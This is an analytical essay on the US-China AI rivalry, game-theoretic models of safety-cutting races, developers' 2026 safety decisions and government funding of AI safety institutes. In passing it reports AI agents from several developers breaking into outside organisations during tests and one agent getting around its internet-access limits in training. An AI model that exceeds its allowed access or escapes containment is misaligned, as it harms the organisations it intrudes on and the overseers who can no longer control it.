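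An incident channel would be useful if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, because Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites in 2026, including an Australian government data portal. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the channel's value would depend on how the text defines an incident and who answers at each end. The governments had not published either detail when he spoke.

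In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed on substance. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems.

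Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that agreement considerably. But neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The word "involved" covers both a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute and one who studies each strike.

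It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders' meeting was a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming. In that article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system.

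The talks do not show that the rivalry is ending, since Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve such talks, but he considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump, that slightly supports the view that a secure lead makes caution easier, though a country gives up much less by talking than by pausing.

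### Which race the evidence supports

The two governments are competing militarily and over industry, chips and international influence. Their documents, budgets and purchases fit that description. There is much less evidence that both governments are racing to AGI. Several American companies are racing to build it. DeepSeek and Alibaba share that ambition but have far fewer chips, and the Chinese state has not visibly concentrated its resources behind them.

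This weakens but does not refute the claim that China would build superintelligence even if the United States stopped. Chinese companies would probably continue, though more slowly without new American work to copy. The Chinese government could also change its policy within months, since it has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. Signs of a change would be an order to pool scarce chips in one or two developers, an end to the publication of leading models, and new restrictions on what AI researchers may publish or where they may travel. Any one of these could have an ordinary commercial or security explanation, but all of them together would be hard to reconcile with a policy aimed mainly at adoption.

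## Whether competition leads developers to cut safety

The clearest race to AGI is between American companies, so the fear that racing makes people careless applies first to them. Researchers have used formal models to explore that fear since at least 2013. In 2026, several developers had to choose publicly between speed and caution, so the theory can now be checked against what they did.

### A race in which safety costs speed

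Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that later work builds on. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
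4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the rival, so a team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by dropping its precautions.

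The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and hostility is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. It would do so, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

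To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety level until the other team gains nothing by overtaking. That happens at 0.4, where overtaking and losing are both worth 0.2 to the other team. The leader then wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. It takes this risk because the other team could overtake it, even though the other team never does.

In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, raising hostility from 0.25 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent. Only the direction of these results means much, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody has measured μ or e for a real developer.

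#### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Suppose hostility is 1, the maximum capability is 2, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can tell it will probably win, so it chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5 per cent risk. If it learns that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

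Knowing a rival's capability can also make the leader more careful. A leader with a capability of 1.2 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.1, it can choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

Which effect is stronger depends on hostility and on how much skill matters. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

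| Hostility (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. Sharing information between rivals increases the risk in the second row but reduces it in the third, where hostility is lower. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With the first row's values and full information, moving from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 per cent.

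### What changes when luck matters or rivals can respond

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of their model but applies it to two states and allows for luck. The paper uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small advantage in performance leads to winning, not how much power the winner gains.

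For example, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time under their formula when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and almost always when it is 30. In the case they plot, with hostility at 0.9, sharing information is riskier than keeping it private only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, even a state with a close rival gains little by dropping a precaution, so both states give up less safety. The warning about too much information therefore depends on the assumption that a tiny advantage settles the race.

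Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk. The United States then greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States also entered the Second World War in between, which could alone explain both the secrecy and the haste.

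They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both sides become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version seems closer to the situation in AI, since a developer in third place can also lose control of a model.

In all these models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

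Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race and by 10 per cent if both slow down to keep pace with safety research. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by slowing down once that risk exceeds about 10 per cent a year. Below that level, they race. For a range of risks above it, either outcome can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. At still higher risks, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

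Here, knowing more about a rival's capabilities makes firms less likely to cut safety, the opposite of the effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model with high hostility. A firm that can choose only once has a reason to cut safety when it learns that a rival is close, but a firm that can respond to its rival can use the same knowledge to check that the rival is still holding back. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, breaking an understanding to slow down becomes more tempting, because one of them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so it seems more realistic to assume that they can respond, at least until one of them expects a final breakthrough that its rivals couldn't answer.

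*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result in a model of two firms. When the risk is high, each firm would stop if and only if the other did. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up. This strengthens the case for outside evaluators, whose reports could show each developer what the others are doing.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at the same rate however firms behave, which leaves out the important possibility that a firm takes staff off safety research to move faster. They also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that counted the harm to everyone else would have more reason to slow down.

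A developer might also go too fast for reasons other than competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, a shared danger that the developer does not fully bear, and the contest with rivals. An impatient developer with no rivals could still take too many risks, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on the public. Merging all the developers into one project would remove the contest but not the other two incentives.

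Findings differ on whether the leader or the follower is more likely to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds off using a risky technology until it has caught up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, human players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how often companies behave this way, but the results suggest that attitudes to risk do not fully explain unsafe choices.

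### What safety measures cost

All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down noticeably. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that the rules under discussion in 2025 would barely slow developers down. He was referring to laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to be transparent, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with attacks that cause mass casualties.

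Alexander starts with the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run tests of this kind, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on similar work. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested using 1 per cent instead. He adds another 1 per cent for measures that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

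If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2 per cent rise in costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander also treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years. On that basis, the rise in costs would set American developers back by about three to six days.

Alexander compares the cost of safety rules with the effect of chip exports, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Without smuggling, the United States was projected to add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and allowing sales of advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two. Even if Alexander has underestimated the cost of safety rules tenfold, they would matter much less than chip policy.

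Alexander supports these rules, and his figures are informal estimates. The main one is based on conversations with unnamed staff. He addresses the objection that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, and concedes that stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially. He thinks Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by algorithms could do more damage than these rules, because it burdens the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI.

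Alexander's estimate is weakest on waiting time. Sacks's objection to a "DMV for AI" was about queues, and a developer that spends only 1 per cent more can still lose months if it has to wait for an assessor. Delay is also the main drawback of slowing down on purpose, and a six-week postponement would lose at least seven times as much time as the 2 per cent in Alexander's calculation. His figures are good evidence that reporting and testing rules like SB 53 would not lose a race, but they do not cover a mandatory pause.

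How much a safety measure sets a developer back also depends on whether its rivals must adopt it too. A law that binds every American developer may barely change their positions relative to one another, but a company that adopts the same measure alone bears the whole burden. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in disclosures to investors, so the warning shows that Anthropic took these effects seriously, but not how large they were.

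### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, citing competitors as a reason. Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. This is the clearest known case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition. The policy resembles the leader's situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take full precautions without losing the race when it is far ahead, but not when a rival is close.

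A developer that drops a safety promise may still take the precaution, though. In the same month, Anthropic began holding back its Mythos model, and it did so until June. Amodei wrote on X in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Selected organisations in Project Glasswing did get access, so Anthropic did not give up all use of the model. Even so, it seems to have accepted a real commercial disadvantage just after dropping its promise to do so.

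In June Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches mocked this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. But a firm in *Racing to Ruin* that truly wants to stop, but only if the others stop, would be expected to make the same offer, so one cannot tell from the offer whether Anthropic was sincere.

#### Pauses after accidents

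OpenAI's pauses followed serious accidents. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of the training for its newest models for two weeks in August. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

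OpenAI therefore accepted delays while its competitors were still releasing models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition always leads developers to cut safety. But a company that cared only about profit might also have paused, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. These decisions show more about how developers respond to a danger that has already embarrassed them than about how they treat one that nobody has seen.

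The accidents might be evidence of haste. KTVU lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by an outside company. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

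Within a few months, four competing developers all failed to contain their models. Hurry and inexperience with a new kind of system are both plausible explanations. Blaming competition calls for evidence of a decision, such as a manager shortening a test to meet a release date or refusing a delay because a rival was close. None of the companies' accounts describes such a decision.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

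Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, is more informative because no accident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the legislation he was proposing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

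The decision also took up staff time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, many of them from teams that train or run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Better security protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, so these steps are not purely a sacrifice. Amodei described the holdups in model releases as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

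Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept selling new products. Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

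Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay.

Rivals used the time. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's releases that autumn ended on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of training would set Anthropic back as much as losing 12 weeks would have a year before. Even if it lost six weeks every year, it would still be moving faster than it used to.

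The delay is therefore moderate evidence against the claim that competition makes unilateral caution impossible. A leading developer gave up some time without a law, an accident or a matching promise from its rivals. It is not yet clear whether Anthropic would do the same if it were behind or lacked the $81 billion from its recent share sale.

#### Competition to be safer

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. In his September essay, he accepted that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom.

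The hiring mechanism is plausible because a small number of researchers have many employers to choose from. In one example of copying, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, although this also followed public pressure. Amodei admits that a company gains influence by leading but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, considers this a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he thinks even its best practices are far from adequate. A company can also copy the practices that recruits notice and neglect those they cannot see.

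### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

Nearly all this evidence from 2026 concerns companies. WPXI reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind them. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over the nearest American competitor, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months over China. The pressure to cut safety should therefore come mainly from domestic rivals.

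Developers tend to cite China when they explain why they cannot stop. Amodei's second essay calls a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This concern could justify limiting how long American developers pause together, but it is a weak reason for any one of them to refuse a delay of a few weeks, since Chinese developers would still be months behind.

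States may be more dangerous rivals than companies in one respect. OpenAI would lose money if Google reached AGI first, but some officials regard a Chinese victory as a catastrophe in itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that belief corresponds to a higher value of e, so the leader needs a wider lead before it will be careful. A government that wants its developers to use their lead for safety work would have to avoid treating a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

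There is little direct evidence that rivalry between governments has made AI less safe. China has delayed its own companies' products for security assessments, while the United States revoked a reporting rule, citing competition as one reason. Neither government has yet had to decide whether to pause one of its own advanced systems when it believed the other was close behind.

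## Government involvement and public money since 2023

Safety advocates who appeal to the race with China usually hope to get public money and legal authority for safety work. The British and American governments have published many of their budgets and their reasons for most of the steps they have taken since 2023, so readers can check what the money paid for. Both countries announced AI safety institutes in the same month and later justified them differently, which allows a rough comparison.

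A stated reason may not be the real one. For example, a minister who wants a testing body may talk about growth because the finance ministry cares about it. The stated reason still matters because it tends to end up in the body's list of tasks, and later officials can cite it when they expand or cut the work.

### Britain moves from safety to security

The British government committed public money to AI before safety became its argument for the spending. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government's announcement, said the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities and make Britain "globally competitive in this strategic technology", without naming a rival country. The announcement also promised safe and reliable AI, but ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure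 and on AI for public services.

The emphasis changed within months. When the investor Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce that summer, Sunak said that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

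The institute would test models for four dangers: helping attackers, harming society (including through bias), weak safeguards and loss of human control. It would not regulate, declare any model safe or decide whether models could be released. Ministers argued that developers' own tests followed no common standard, and that only governments could run some national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. Safety was therefore the main reason for creating the institute, but its scope included security from the start.

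In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name would reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

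Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias, a subject on the 2023 list. His claim is better supported on loss of control. Ten days later, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves and how people could control a misaligned system.

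The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. This was a prediction, since the partnership's stated job was to assess risks. Kyle's announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. This was a clearer conflict of interest, because the government was preparing to rely on a company whose models its own institute tests.

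In July 2026 the government abolished its technology ministry and moved AI policy and its dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office too. This puts it closer to the centre of power, but the move was part of a wider reorganisation of government, so it is weak evidence that race arguments had any effect.

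### The United States moves from safety to competition

The American institute also began with a focus on safety. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Its job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 combined safety with security and competition. Its title starts with advancing "the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" and ends with fostering AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing and told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

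The memorandum, a document about national leadership, gave safety testers a formal role, which is close to what advocates of an alliance with the state want. But the institute already had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through testing agreements signed that August.

Trump's January 2025 order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He justified the change mainly on grounds of competition but kept national security tests.

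People who follow the centre disagree about how much changed. In a response by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

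The list of tasks partly supports both of them. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. But Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples did not include loss of control. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. I find this more worrying than the change of name, because it gives CAISI a reason to play down test results that foreign regulators could use against American companies.

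By March 2026 the language of competition had gone further. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI were:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

#### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers so that AI can speed up research. It opens by placing the United States in "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

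The stated reason for Genesis is competition. Its comparison to the Manhattan Project recalls the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted. However, Genesis builds a platform for science and leaves the race to AGI to companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the organisations that signed agreements to take part.

#### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

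On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

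ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces a post in which Trump said the companies "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People" in the accord. The accord mostly covers safety and accountability. It brought the companies closer to the president but gave no public body the power to inspect a model or stop its release.

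Five days later Trump used the same post to create the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect Americans' interests. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton gave competition as the reason for urgency, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026).

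Some of the force's work concerns safety. Clayton has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. His team will also review how companies and agencies report hacks and other AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

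Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* lists the other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which employs the government's own model testers. ETV Bharat reports that David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advise the president on AI. Nvidia would gain from looser chip export controls, but Huang's access alone does not show that he has moved policy toward them.

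### What the money paid for

The table shows the main sums for AI in both countries. American budget years begin in October of the previous calendar year. A dash means these budgets and announcements give no separate figure.

| Period | Safety testing and research | Capability and computing | Defence contracts with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | £100m for the taskforce that became the institute | About £900m for a supercomputer and research computing | – |
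| United States, budget year 2024 | About $10m for the institute, according to Granted AI | – | – |
| United States, 2025 | About $10m for the institute, according to Granted AI | More than $320m for the Genesis Mission | Up to $800m for four developers |
| Britain, 2025–26 | £66m a year for the institute | – | – |
| United States, budget year 2026 | At least $55m for NIST's AI work, including up to $10m for CAISI | – | – |
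| Britain, autumn 2026 | An extra £120m for the institute; £40m for a unit on rogue AI agents | £140m for Sovereign AI; £18m for a chip design academy | – |
| United States, budget year 2027 (requested) | $28m for CAISI | – | – |

The $800 million is the combined ceiling on four Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each, awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. Actual spending may be much lower. Britain's £900 million was a promise, and the Labour government shelved much of the computing programme in 2024 to save money, then revived part of it. The American figures leave out safety research at other agencies.

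For the 2026 budget year, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post, wrongly treats the whole $55 million as CAISI's. It also puts the centre's funding at $10 million in each of the two previous years. If that figure is right, the testing budget did not grow over two years in which talk of beating China got louder and the Pentagon offered developers contracts worth up to 80 times as much.

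The 2027 request would more than double CAISI's budget, from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. They say the increase would support America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as well as tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models. This is the best evidence that a race argument can bring more money to a testing body. But Congress has to approve the request, and some of the money would pay for promoting American AI abroad.

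The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. Most of the $993 million cut would come from local projects that members of Congress had added ($663 million) and from a programme that helps small manufacturers ($175 million). The laboratories, whose measurement work CAISI can draw on, would lose about $115 million while CAISI grew. The White House justified the cut on grounds unrelated to China, accusing NIST of wasteful spending, according to Government Executive (2026), and of pursuing "a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk.

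Export controls received more money than testing. Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, $235 million for 2026 to keep sensitive technologies from "foreign adversaries", in the words of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. The White House then asked for an increase of $215 million for 2027, which is more than 12 times CAISI's increase. The U.S. government called it the largest investment in the bureau's history. The bureau polices many goods besides AI chips, but part of this money could count as safety spending for someone who thinks a longer American lead would buy time for safety and that the time would be used that way.

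#### Britain's 2026 package

In October 2026 the British government promised much more money for both AI safety and capability. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute but did not specify how many years it would cover. If spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year to a budget of £66 million.

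techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million of the package as AI security. Most of that is for defending the country against attacks, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. These programmes could save lives in a disaster caused by AI, but they would not make a model safer. If one counts only the institute and the £40 million unit that will investigate rogue agents, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports, safety gets £160 million and capability £158 million.

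Government support for AI companies and government funding for AI security overlap. The Sovereign AI programme runs procurement competitions to give British companies an early customer, and one of them also pays for security tests of AI agents, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

As part of the package, OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, up to twice the £100 million it will receive in public money. The credits cost the companies less than their listed price, since the companies charge more for a model than it costs to run, but the laboratory may come to depend on the credits. The industry body techUK had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. Companies also have fairly little reason to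 object to testing that carries no power to block a release.

### Whether race arguments brought the money

The United States spent far less on safety testing than Britain, the opposite of what one would expect if race arguments were the main way to get money for it. At the exchange rates of October 2026, the British institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million, or eight times CAISI's current budget. In 2023 the British government claimed to be "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country", and it justified this mainly by citing risks to the public.

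Race arguments were already familiar in Washington, where Zuckerberg had warned the Senate about Chinese competition in 2018, but Congress gave the new American institute only about $10 million. The comparison suggests that governments can fund safety work without believing in a race, and that believing in one does not ensure generous funding.

A comparison of only Britain and the United States can't show much, because the two countries differ in several other ways. A British government with a majority in Parliament can fund a project quickly, while an American president has to bargain with Congress. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took a personal interest in AI safety and wanted to host a summit. Britain also had less to lose from scrutiny of frontier developers, because most of them are American.

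The British case was also partly about competitiveness, since the first £100 million came with promises of sovereign capability and a "science and technology superpower". Ministers may have decided how to use that money because of a safety argument, even though they had first promised it for competitiveness. That would be encouraging for advocates in a different way, because it would mean they can redirect a budget that other people argued for.

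The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives another explanation for the October 2026 increase, linking it to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did say the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", but he made that argument about chips and British companies as well as security. The incidents cannot explain the White House's request for CAISI, which was made in April, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

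Some American advocates appeal to American leadership when they ask for testing money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which ARI hosts on its website, members of the House call NIST's work on testing and security critical to "maintaining the United States' edge". When Congress passed the 2026 budget, ARI president Brad Carson welcomed the money as a sign that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI". These arguments may have protected CAISI from deeper cuts, but nobody can tell from the budget alone, since the same members might have voted for the money on safety grounds. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", a name that fits either the safety or the leadership argument.

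Defence contracts are also hard to attribute to race arguments. Armed forces buy software for planning, translation and image analysis, and the Pentagon was using AI to analyse drone footage in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Arguments about China probably made larger contracts easier to defend, but some purchases would have happened anyway. The same applies to British public spending on computing, which ministers justified largely by its benefits for growth and public services.

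#### The comparison with Sputnik

The best precedent for a race leading to more science funding is the American response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. In 1958 Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, rose from about $40 million in 1957 to more than $130 million in 1959.

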